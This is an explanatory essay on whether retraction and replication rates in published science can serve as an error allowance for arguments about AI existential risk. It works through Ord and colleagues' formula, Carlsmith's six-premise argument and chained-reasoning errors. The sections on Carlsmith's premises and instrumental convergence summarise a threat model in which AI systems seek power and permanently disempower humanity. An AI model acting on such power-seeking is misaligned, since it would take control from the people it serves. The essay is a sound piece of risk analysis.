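# Do the error rates of published science apply to arguments about AI risk?

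## What an error rate for arguments is and why AI risk discussions borrow one

An AI risk argument is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, which here means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Most such arguments rely on a chain of premises about what people will build and how the resulting systems will behave. Some writers also attach probabilities, which vary widely. *We made a map of the doom debate* (2026), by Sean Herrington and his team, puts the computer scientist Yann LeCun's estimate of the chance of human extinction at under 0.01% and that of another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, at over 99.99%.

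Anyone who uses one of these numbers must also decide how far to trust the argument behind it. Researchers on catastrophic risk have used error rates in published science as a stand-in for how often their own arguments go wrong. Journals retract, or formally withdraw, some of the papers they have published, and other findings fail replication, meaning that a new study with new data does not support them. Records of these failures give a rough idea of how often published work goes wrong. The comparison is awkward for AI risk arguments because they are mostly conceptual, resting on definitions, analogies, intuitions and inference, with little measurement.

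An error rate is the share of arguments of some kind that are unsound. It is easily confused with an error allowance, which is the probability someone assigns to one particular argument being unsound. To get an allowance from a rate, one has to pick a reference class, the set of past cases whose record stands in for the new one. A 2021 report on AI risk could be grouped with published papers, philosophical arguments, or forecasts made decades ahead, and each choice could give a different allowance.

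### The formula

Suppose a group of experts examines a possible catastrophe and reports that its probability is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, call it naive to adopt that figure directly. The experts are fallible, and their one in a billion holds only if their argument is sound. Write X for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound", and read the vertical bar as "given". What the experts have supplied is P(X|A). What everyone else wants is P(X), and the laws of probability connect the two:

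P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(not A) is the error allowance. In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument looks very solid, so they set P(not A) at one in a thousand. They also suppose that the catastrophe would be very unlikely even if the argument failed, and set P(X|not A) at one in a thousand. The sound case then contributes just under one in a billion (0.999 × 10⁻⁹) and the unsound case contributes one in a million (10⁻³ × 10⁻³). The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The experts' figure barely affects this total, which would still be about one in a million if they had reported one in a trillion.

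"Sound" has a looser meaning here than in logic. An argument is sound if its theory, model and calculations are all good enough for people to rely on its conclusion. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is strictly false but adequate for many purposes, though not for calculating the orbits of electrons. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a value for P(X|not A), which cannot simply be set to zero.

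The correction raises the estimate in this example only because the reported figure is so low that almost any probability one might assign without the argument is higher. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about the argument lowers very high estimates, and that a small allowance for error barely changes those in between, as when 10% becomes 10.001%. An allowance of one in a thousand would hardly change a forecast of a 5% chance of AI catastrophe. So if error rates matter to the middling AI forecasts, it is because the right rate might be much larger than one in a thousand.

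Scott Alexander made the same point without the algebra in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay that other writers were linking to by January 2011. He imagines that the polling site FiveThirtyEight builds an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Alexander's own confidence would be a good deal lower, since political scientists get confused and programmers leave bugs far more often than once in a billion times. He distinguishes the confidence stated within an argument from the confidence one should have after allowing for the argument being wrong. If the argument fails, he thinks the probability should move back towards the prior, which is whatever one would have believed without the argument and which he takes to be 50% for a two-way race. A one in a billion chance for a single lottery ticket among a billion needs no such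 correction, because that is already the prior, and a mistake about how the lottery works is as likely to help the ticket's owner as to hurt him. Alexander also points out that someone who is 99% confident in an argument can let it lower a probability by a factor of a hundred at most, however small a probability the argument gives.

People who discuss AI risk have adopted the distinction. The map that Herrington's team built lets users label an estimate as their "inside view", which comes from their own model of how things work, or as their "outside view", which also accounts for how far to trust that model.

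### Where an argument can fail

To get a grip on P(not A), Ord and colleagues split soundness into three parts. T stands for the theories being adequate, M for the model being adequate and C for the calculations being correct, and on the assumption that calculating correctly has nothing to do with the other two,

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

A theory is general background, such as general relativity, or the research practice that a field takes for granted. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth failed at this level. He calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the planet's temperature and the conduction of heat. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which also supplies heat.

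A model applies the theory to a particular case. The modeler has to decide which bodies and processes to include and what values to give the parameters. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 understood the physics well enough, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

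Calculation turns the model into a number. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessment, so they looked at hospital drug charts, where roughly 1–2% of doses were wrong, and from that guessed a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

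Small chances of error add up over a long argument. Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator at Brookhaven in New York State, some people feared that it could create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. A 1999 paper put the risk at under two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with around 30 steps. Even with only a one in ten thousand chance of a slip at each step, the chance of at least one slip is about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. The argument did have a flaw. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying the Earth, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet whether or not such collisions were dangerous. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years.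 Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, so finding a flaw in a risk estimate does not show whether the true risk is higher or lower.

An argument can't be used to estimate the probability that it is itself unsound, P(not A). Its author can guard against the failure of one part by offering a second line of reasoning for the same point, but allowing for the failure of the whole takes a separate argument, and the obvious evidence for that is how often other arguments have failed. Ord and colleagues took their first figure from the rate at which journals retract papers, which they treated as a lower bound because many seriously flawed papers are never retracted. The papers were biomedical, and Ord and colleagues went on to discuss the risk from a particle accelerator, so the method borrowed from another field from the beginning. They acknowledged that different branches of science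 may have different error rates.

### An AI risk argument with numbers

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out what he took to be the core argument for worrying about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose objectives differ from what people intended. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* later turned his breakdown of the argument into a software model, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table matching his premises to its own claims.

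The argument concerns systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make plans and carry them out, and that understand fairly accurately what they would gain from getting power over people. Each probability below assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| By 2070: | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
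| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
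| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and later raised his estimate. He needs the sixth premise because he defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and someone might think a future run by AI would be good. The premise is automatically true under the definition given at the start.

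He asked readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. His estimate ranged from about 0.1% to about 40% when he used low-end and high-end values for the premises, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

Dividing the argument into theory, model and calculation gives a very different result here than for the collider. Almost nothing can go wrong in the calculation, which any reader can redo in a minute. More can go wrong in the model, which consists of the six probabilities and the decision to split the story into those six steps. Critics objected to the split. When Carlsmith posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* for feedback, a commenter raised the multiple-stage fallacy: a person reluctant to give any single step a very high probability will get a low answer from a long chain almost regardless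 of the facts. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raised a related concern, that asking how humanity might avoid catastrophe, when the harder task is to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, could bias everyone's estimates downward. Carlsmith replied that although a long argument can exaggerate how many separate conditions must hold, a short one can hide some of them. He also reran the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he doubted that this was much of a check because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

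The theory behind the argument is another possible source of error. Premises 3 to 5 draw on the idea that capable planning agents will tend to want power because power helps with almost any goal. The broader thesis, that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, is usually called instrumental convergence. It is a claim about agents in general, and multiplying the premises' probabilities carefully does not make it more or less likely to be true. Doubts about the theory led Nuño Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023), to lower his own probability somewhat. He thought many of the early arguments were about idealised mathematical agents that do not much resemble today's deep learning systems, and he was unsure which of the old concerns carry over.

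Sempere's adjustment is in effect an allowance for error, and Carlsmith made one too. He reported a "background sense" that visions of the future of this type are generally wrong, and he noted that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for worrying about it. He tried to work both doubts into his probabilities. This makes the formula harder to apply, because P(X|A) must assume that the argument is sound, and Carlsmith's 5% already includes some of the discount for error. Anyone who discounts it again for unsoundness may be counting the same doubt twice.

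The formula also needs P(X|not A), and people start from different estimates of it. Carlsmith's background sense lowers his. The commenter who raised the multiple-stage fallacy thought that, barring exciting surprises, the world looked headed for this kind of catastrophe, and that 94% confidence in the opposite needed much more evidence. Learning that Carlsmith's argument had failed would therefore not reassure the commenter much.

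### Why a rate from science may not fit

Published science is mostly empirical, and its errors are often measurement errors, such as a contaminated sample, a sample that is too small, or a mislabelled column. Conceptual arguments contain few measurements, but they can fail because an analogy does not hold or a word changes meaning between premises. Retractions and failed replications are not natural ways to record such errors.

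Most published papers have also been vetted, meaning formally checked by people other than their authors, through peer review, replication or a commissioned review. AI risk arguments have often circulated as reports, books and forum posts. In *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a response to a 2018 talk, the writer complained that "We have no good critics", meaning that he knew of nobody both qualified to refute the arguments and seriously invested in doing so. Sceptics in machine learning found the arguments so obviously misguided that they did not think a detailed answer was worth their time.

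Scientists can also usually re-examine the thing they described. Ord and colleagues recommend testing a risk estimate against smaller, more common accidents of the same sort, and having others reproduce the work independently. But in 2021 Carlsmith was writing about systems that nobody had built, interacting with society several decades in the future. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* grants that such risks are inevitably somewhat speculative, since by the time there is concrete evidence it may be too late.

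People draw three conclusions from these differences. Some think arguments about AI risk have a higher error rate than published science, because they mostly lack the measurements and outside checks that expose mistakes in science. Others think the rate is lower, because readers can inspect every step of a short argument, and it avoids many of the problems that invalidate scientific papers, such as bad data, statistical flukes and slips in long calculations. Still others think the error rate of science is no evidence about the error rate of AI risk arguments, because the two kinds of work fail in such different ways.

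## What retraction and replication rates measure

All three answers compare AI risk arguments with the error rate of published science, but there are several such rates, and the highest are thousands of times the lowest. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 of the biomedical papers that Ord and colleagues started from. When a large project tried to replicate findings from the social and behavioural sciences, about half of the papers failed.

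Much of that gap exists because the two figures measure different things, and neither measures unsoundness, which is what the error allowance is about. A journal may retract a paper with sound results because the author had already published them elsewhere. A sound study can fail to replicate by chance, or because the new study tested a different sort of people. An unsound study can also replicate if the second team repeats the first team's mistake, for instance by asking a survey question that everyone misunderstands.

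### Counting retractions

*Retracted articles in rehabilitation* defines retracted papers as those so flawed that readers cannot rely on their conclusions, whether because of honest error or misconduct. The raw retraction rate of 6.3 in 100,000 comes from *How many scientific papers should be retracted?* (2007), a letter by Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues, and covers MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles from over 5,000 journals. Cokol and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate that journals would have retracted between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal had received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues concluded that the chance of a flawed argument was above one in a thousand, and admitted that the figure in their own worked example was therefore rather optimistic.

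In the model, leading journals have higher retraction rates because their papers are read more closely. That is probably part of the explanation, but editors at leading journals also favor surprising results, which are more likely to be wrong. Publishing there helps a career more, which gives people more reason to cheat. If these factors matter much, the 1% estimate is too high for ordinary journals. Other researchers have called this kind of extrapolation too simplistic.

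Journals now retract a much larger share of papers than when Cokol and colleagues did their count. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports 14,717 retractions among 24.5 million papers from 1999 to 2022 in PubMed, the public index that includes MEDLINE. That is 6.0 in 10,000, almost ten times the older rate. Across all fields, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, found about 31,000 retractions among 107 million works from 1992 to 2021, or roughly 3 in 10,000. The rate for works from 2021 alone was 12 in 10,000, and over the whole period the rate doubled about every 5.6 years.

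Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens*, used a different database and got higher numbers. They counted over 46,000 retractions among nearly 42 million articles from 2000 to 2024, a rate of 0.11%. They cite a 2023 report in *Nature* that the annual rate had passed 0.2% in 2022. Their own figure for papers from 2022 is about 0.41%.

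Retractions have risen either because papers have got worse or because more people are checking them, and Venturini and colleagues say they cannot separate the two. They point out that the typical delay between publication and retraction fell from about 21 years for papers from 1992 to about two years for recent papers, which suggests faster detection. Part of that fall is automatic, since a paper from 2015 cannot yet have a 21-year delay. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, which keeps a database of retractions, thinks more checking explains most of the rise. He compares it to cancer screening, which finds cases that would otherwise have gone unseen. If he is right, a retraction rate depends as much on how hard people look as on how many papers are bad.

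The rate also depends heavily on the field. Zhou and colleagues found about 3 retractions per 10,000 papers in physics and 32 per 10,000 in electrical engineering and computer science. Journals have retracted 32% of the 2022 papers on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers (1,609 of 5,026). Zhou and colleagues attribute extremes like this to organised fraud, which they think targets fast-growing topics. That 32% would therefore be a badly misleading error allowance for an honest argument about how people will use computers.

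### Why journals retract papers

Ord and colleagues set deliberate fraud aside. They believed most retractions were for unintentional errors, citing a study that found this was true of 62% of those between 1982 and 2002. On that view, the retraction rate is a reasonable, if low, estimate of how often honest researchers make serious mistakes.

Broader and later counts make this much harder to believe. Grieneisen and Zhang (2012), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature*, examined 4,449 retractions from 1928 to 2011. They found that 47% involved alleged publishing misconduct, such as plagiarism, 20% involved alleged research misconduct, and 42% involved questionable data or interpretations. These shares add up to more than 100% because some notices gave several reasons. Bradford, in *Rising Retraction Rates*, reports that misconduct accounted for 60% of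 retractions as of April 2026. *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* counts error as a separate category, though it covers only 181 papers. It attributes 63.0% of those retractions to misconduct and 21.5% to error, and the rest had no stated reason.

One cause of retractions is paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of manuscripts containing fabricated or stolen data. Bradford attributes about a fifth of the retractions in health and basic life science between 2016 and 2025 to them. Another cause is fake peer review, in which someone rigs the review a paper is supposed to pass before publication. For 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, Zhou and colleagues count over 6,400 retractions for fake review, 2,300 involving paper mills and 2,100 associated with AI-generated content, with some papers in more than one group.

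Publishers often withdraw such papers in bulk. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account of the problem, says that the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023. Zhou and colleagues count just over 14,000 retraction notices worldwide that year, so Hindawi seems to account for more than half of them. In April 2025 the publisher Sage retracted nearly 700 articles from one journal.

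Very little of this applies to conceptual arguments. Their authors can be dishonest or plagiarise, but they usually have no data to fabricate. Removing the 60% of retractions that Bradford attributes to misconduct would reduce Zhou and colleagues' average from 0.11% to about 0.04%, though this calculation is rough because the two figures come from different databases. It suggests that the rising retraction rate is no reason to increase the error allowance for an honest argument.

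### Mistakes that stay in print

The rate of honest error must be higher than 0.04%, because most honest mistakes never lead to a retraction, and many are too small to warrant one. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of statistical results were wrong, largely through rounding and transcription errors. A journal can correct or ignore such errors without retracting the paper.

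Someone has to notice a larger mistake, report it and persuade a journal to act. *A Case Study of a Retracted Systematic Review* (2005) describes journals as reluctant to announce an error unless the author admits it, and authors as reluctant to admit errors because doing so can damage their careers. Even proven fraud did not always lead to a retraction. After one researcher notified the journals that had published 60 fraudulent articles by a single scientist, PubMed marked only seven of them as retracted. A 2023 study of more than 17,000 papers that readers had reported on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, found that only 21.5% had been corrected. Some of the complaints were presumably mistaken, but it would be surprising if nearly four in five were.

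Scientists may also see no need for a retraction. The immunologist Mark Hanson told Bradford that "the community just moves on from bad studies". Journals don't normally retract a paper because later work has superseded it, either. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was unsound in the sense that Ord and colleagues use, but his mistake was to rely on the physics of his day, which would not be grounds for retraction. An AI risk argument could easily fail in the same way, if its reasoning is careful but its picture of advanced AI is mistaken. Retraction statistics contain almost no information about such failures.

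### Replicating findings in the social sciences

Replication projects choose a set of findings and test them whether or not anyone has complained about them. The largest recent one is part of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme of 865 researchers with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*.

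The programme drew 3,900 papers from well-known journals, published from 2009 to 2018 in fields such as psychology, economics, education and political science. A claim qualified only if it was a positive result based on statistical inference from real data about people. Teams began replications for 198 of 1,500 eligible papers and finished them for 164. The original selection was random, but the selection for replication was not, because it depended on which studies were feasible and which researchers were interested. Psychology made up 24% of the original papers and 35% of the completed replications.

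The teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. The new studies were large enough that the typical one had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one first reported. Tyner and colleagues counted a replication as successful if it gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original.

By that standard, 151 of 274 claims replicated, or 55.1%. Some papers contributed several claims, so Tyner and colleagues also weighted the results to count each paper once, and the rate was then 49.3%. With this weighting, 40.4% of papers showed no significant effect when replicated, and 9.7% showed a significant effect with a different pattern. Success rates in the six broad disciplines ranged from 42.5% to 63.1%, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

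The effects that did appear were usually weaker. Tyner and colleagues measured them with Pearson's r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step. The median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was inevitable because the project tested only positive results, some of which will have owed their size to luck that a replication is unlikely to repeat. A new study is also more likely to miss a real but exaggerated effect than the 99.6% figure implies.

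The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues used thirteen criteria and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The strictest requires the original effect to lie within the replication's confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the new data, so a replication can fail by finding a larger effect as well as a smaller one. The most generous requires only that the old and new evidence combined still support the claim. This favors the claim, because the old evidence was selected for being positive.

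"Half of findings fail" is a fair summary of the results by one criterion, in one set of fields, for the papers that teams managed to repeat. It does not mean that half of the original studies were unsound. A replication always changes something, and its designers have to decide whether the change matters. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study that used President Obama to test Americans' political behaviour. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of wherever the participants live. A different result could mean that the original finding was wrong, or that it was right about Obama in 2009 but does not hold under the new conditions.

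### Checking the same data again

SCORE also included two checks that need no new data. One was reproducibility, which tests whether repeating the same analysis on the same data gives the same numbers. Failures usually come from coding mistakes, transcription errors or bad record-keeping, so this is close to a test of what Ord and colleagues call calculation. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) could get the data for only 24% of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers they tested, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% reproduced at least approximately.

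Some of the failures were probably not the original authors' mistakes. When authors had shared both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately. Only 38% did when analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, a step that might itself cause a mismatch.

The other check was robustness, meaning whether a finding survives a different but reasonable analysis. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes how at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 studies, choosing their own methods. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a narrow margin, and 57% did with a margin four times as wide. The analysts' conclusions were more consistent with the original studies. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, found no effect or nothing conclusive 24% of the time,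 and found the opposite effect 2% of the time.

Of these tests, robustness checks have the closest counterpart in conceptual work. Choosing which variables to include in an analysis is like deciding how to divide an AI risk argument into premises, because either choice can lead to a different answer from the same material. Carlsmith ran a small robustness check when he redid his argument with three premises, but he did it himself, whereas SCORE used several analysts who worked independently.

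### Predicting which papers will fail

An average error rate is less useful if people can tell good papers from bad ones. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), a summary by the non-profit that coordinated the replications, describes two tests of whether they can. In one, groups held a structured discussion of each claim before judging it. In the other, participants traded in a market on whether claims would replicate. On the measures that favoured them most, the two methods were right 76% and 78% of the time. About half of the claims replicated, so guessing would have been right about half of the time.

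People can therefore do much better than applying the average to every paper, at least when judging familiar kinds of statistical findings. Someone who thinks an argument is unusually careful or sloppy has some justification for moving away from the average. The studies give less support for confidence in any single judgment, because the forecasters were still wrong more than one time in five.

The three automated methods SCORE tried, one of them a prediction market populated by bots, did worse, and none consistently identified the claims that would replicate. The Center for Open Science says this is a reason for caution about earlier, more encouraging results. It also reports that the measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, so a paper's success on one test is weak evidence of how it would do on another.

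Editors also use software to search for suspect papers, such as the Problematic Paper Screener, which *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* mentions. Much of this software looks for signs of fabrication, such as duplicated images or strangely worded phrases. *Predicting retracted research* explores machine-learning methods that would flag doubtful manuscripts early, so that editors and reviewers could focus on them. A program trained on past retractions learns to recognise the kinds of papers journals have retracted, mostly for misconduct, so it could work as intended and still pass an honest paper with a bad argument.

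### Which figures could apply to a conceptual argument

SCORE's replications required a statistical result, so conceptual arguments would not have qualified. But these arguments often contain some calculation, and many cite empirical findings as premises, so parts of the scientific record may still be relevant to parts of the argument. The table gives every figure as a failure rate, so a higher number always means more error.

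| Measure | What it counts | Failure rate | Part that could apply to a conceptual argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw retractions in MEDLINE, from Cokol and colleagues | Biomedical papers that journals withdrew | 0.0063% | Almost none, since many AI risk arguments never appeared in a journal |
| Modelled retractions, from Cokol and colleagues | Biomedical papers that journals would withdraw if all got the scrutiny of the leading ones | 0.1–1% | Serious mistakes that close readers would notice |
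| Recent retractions, from Venturini and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues | Papers in all fields that journals withdrew, mostly for misconduct | 0.03% for 1992–2021; 0.11% for 2000–2024; 0.41% for papers from 2022 | The minority of cases that involve honest error |
| Flawed statistics, cited by Ord and colleagues | Wrong statistical results in two leading journals | About 11% of results | Slips in whatever arithmetic the argument contains |
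| Failed reproductions, from Miske and colleagues | Papers whose numbers did not come out even approximately the same from the same data | 26% of papers tested | Slips in calculation, and steps that the author did not explain fully |
| Changed conclusions, from the SCORE robustness study | Reanalyses of the same data that did not reach the original conclusion | 26% of reanalyses | The choice of premises and the way the author divides them up |
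| Failed replications, from Tyner and colleagues | Papers whose positive findings did not reappear in a new study | 51%, or 25–71% depending on the criterion | Experimental or survey findings that the argument uses as premises |

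## The view that AI risk arguments fail more often than published science

Most of the papers used to estimate how often published science fails had already passed peer review. Ord and colleagues treated the retraction rate as a minimum, since many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Some people conclude that arguments about AI risk, most of which have not been peer reviewed, ought to contain serious mistakes more often.

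This inference depends on how often authors make mistakes before review. Suppose 20% of scientific manuscripts have a serious flaw, and reviewers catch half of the flawed ones and pass all the sound ones. Out of every hundred manuscripts, 10 flawed and 80 sound ones are published, so 11% of published papers are flawed. Unreviewed arguments would do worse, at 20%, if their authors made mistakes as often as the scientists did. But a short conceptual argument has no data to mishandle. If only 5% of such arguments were flawed, they would have a lower error rate than the published papers. Nobody has measured how often either the manuscripts or the arguments are flawed before review.

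There is some evidence that unchecked work is worse than people expect. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in around 88% of spreadsheets in actual use. But spreadsheets are mostly calculation, and an argument like Carlsmith's contains almost none.

The view is also a stronger or weaker claim depending on which scientific error rate is used for comparison. Few people would deny that AI risk arguments fail more often than one time in a thousand, which is roughly how often journals retract papers. It is much harder to show that they fail more often than social science papers, about half of which failed to replicate.

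### Steps that no experiment checks

When a scientist makes a wrong assumption, other people can often test the result. People forecasting an AI catastrophe mostly lack that protection. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk to the effective altruism movement, Ben Garfinkel said that people trying to influence the very long-run future get weak feedback because that future hasn't happened yet.

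Some sceptics base this view on the argument of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, that people learn what causes what only from experience. The claim that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, would cause a catastrophe is a claim about cause and effect. Nobody has any experience of such a system, and more careful thought cannot replace that experience. Hume also advised people making practical plans not to connect "too long a chain of consequences together", because something was sure to upset their reasoning. These sceptics want people to be less certain about AI risk, but they do not necessarily think the risk is small. Hume's principle counts equally against anyone who is sure that superintelligent systems would be safe.

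Taken strictly, it would also rule out forecasts that most people accept. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth without first observing such a collision, because they have tested their theory of gravity on many other bodies. The strength of such a forecast depends on how closely the tested cases resemble the new one. An AI risk argument can also draw on experience when its premises concern behaviour that researchers can look for in existing systems.

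In his talk, Garfinkel used the way machine learning had developed to question a premise of the AI risk argument. In the classic story, a factory owner tells a superintelligent machine to maximise paperclip production, and it takes over the world's resources to do so. That machine is already capable when it gets its goal, but machine learning researchers usually choose a goal or a form of feedback first, and the system becomes more capable as it trains. They have also trained systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody could specify those skills precisely. Garfinkel, who said he was not a technical researcher, therefore wondered why human preferences should be so much harder for a machine to learn. He did not claim to have refuted the argument.

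Experiments can also take a long time to expose a mistake. Ord and colleagues mention that for more than 30 years biologists miscounted human chromosomes as 48, when there are 46. The social science findings that failed to replicate came from studies that had data from the start, but it took a second team to find the problem. There is good evidence that repeating a study exposes errors. It is a plausible guess that conceptual arguments contain more errors because nobody can repeat them, but no study compares similar arguments with and without such tests.

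### How mistakes add up over a chain

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, the philosopher of science William Wimsatt (1981) considered a derivation with *m* steps, each with a small chance *p* of failing independently of the others. The chance that they all succeed is (1 − *p*)ᵐ, which shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. He concluded, "Fallible thinkers should avoid long serial chains of reasoning". A metal chain is as strong as its weakest link, but in his view an argument is weaker than its weakest step, because any of the other steps might fail as well.

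If an AI risk argument has six steps, and each has a 10% chance of containing a hidden mistake, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. A hidden mistake is one the author has not noticed and so has not allowed for in any stated probability. Carlsmith's 65% for his first premise allows for the possibility that nobody will be able to build the systems he describes, but not for the possibility that "planning" means something different in a later premise. The 47% is therefore an error allowance, P(not A), and does not directly measure the chance of a catastrophe.

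| Chance of a hidden mistake in each step | At least one in 6 steps | At least one in 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 6% | 26% |
| 10% | 47% | 96% |

The collider safety argument had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues supposed a 0.01% chance of error in each. On that assumption, it is far less likely to fail than the imaginary AI argument, even though it is five times as long. Almost all of the difference comes from assuming a 10% chance of error in each step of the AI argument. Length would not explain a higher failure rate for AI risk arguments, since scientific arguments are often longer.

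The best reason to expect a high error rate is that the steps in these arguments use vague concepts. Garfinkel complained that arguments for AI catastrophe often rely on "fuzzy, abstract concepts" such as optimisation power, general intelligence and goals, along with toy examples like the paperclip factory. Nuño Sempere is sceptical in his 2023 essay for a similar reason, because he distrusts long reasoning with imprecise concepts. A physicist can check a step by redoing the algebra, but there is no comparable procedure for deciding whether two premises use "goal" in the same sense. It is therefore reasonable to expect more mistakes per step than in physics, though this doesn't establish whether the rate is 2% or 20%.

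The 47% figure is also correct only if mistakes in different steps are unrelated, which is unlikely. If several premises use the same confused idea of a goal, they will fail together. If each step still has a 10% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 10% when mistakes always occur together and 60% when no two ever do. In an intermediate case, there might be a 5% chance of one misconception that ruins all six steps, with the rest of each step's 10% arising separately. The chance of at least one mistake is then about 31%. Shared causes make the argument less likely to contain an error, but the errors that do occur are harder to repair.

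There is also no correct number of steps. Carlsmith presented his argument with six premises and again with three. If each premise has a 10% chance of a hidden mistake, the three-premise version has a 27% chance of containing at least one. But rewriting an argument in fewer steps doesn't remove its mistakes, so each step in a shorter version should have a higher chance of error. An estimate that uses 10% per step regardless depends partly on how finely the author chose to divide the argument.

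Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI catastrophe, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the objection a commenter raised against Carlsmith's six premises. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had cleared four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of clearing the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky thought people who imagine a candidate clearing the early hurdles don't revise their opinion of the candidate nearly enough. He thought they also overlook other routes to the outcome and tend to give middling probabilities.

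His critics doubted that this was a fallacy. Yudkowsky had also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that frozen bodies could one day be revived. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did take the earlier stages into account, and he wanted more examples before anyone called the method a trap. A commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. The warning about middling numbers does apply to the 47%, though. Many people would find a 10% chance that a step contains a mistake modest and a 1% chance overconfident, even without evidence for either.

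### One chain or several

Wimsatt's remedy for long chains is to reach the same conclusion in several independent ways, because the conclusion then loses its support only if all of them fail. If two independent arguments each have a 47% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 22%. The philosopher Charles Peirce made a similar point in 1868, when he wrote that reasoning should resemble a cable of many slender fibres.

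Ord and colleagues found this structure in a 2008 analysis by physicists of whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a dangerous black hole. The physicists argued that any black hole would quickly evaporate. A black hole that did not evaporate probably could not lose its electric charge, and a charged one would be harmless because cosmic rays would already have produced others like it. If both arguments failed, the survival of dense stars showed that black holes capable of consuming the Earth quickly did not exist. Each later argument partly protects the conclusion if the earlier ones fail.

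The case for AI risk may also rest on several arguments rather than a single six-step chain. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out ten, with selected counterarguments. The first, which resembles Carlsmith's, is that people will build systems that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems competent enough to achieve them. If all ten arguments were independent, and each had a 47% chance of being unsound, the chance that all were unsound would be about one in 2,000.

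The arguments are unlikely to be that independent. Wimsatt warns of "illusory robustness", which arises when people wrongly assume their lines of evidence are independent. Arguments that all assume AI will become far more capable than people would fail together if that assumption were false. A list of ten arguments therefore justifies a smaller error allowance than a single chain does, but probably nowhere near as small as one in 2,000.

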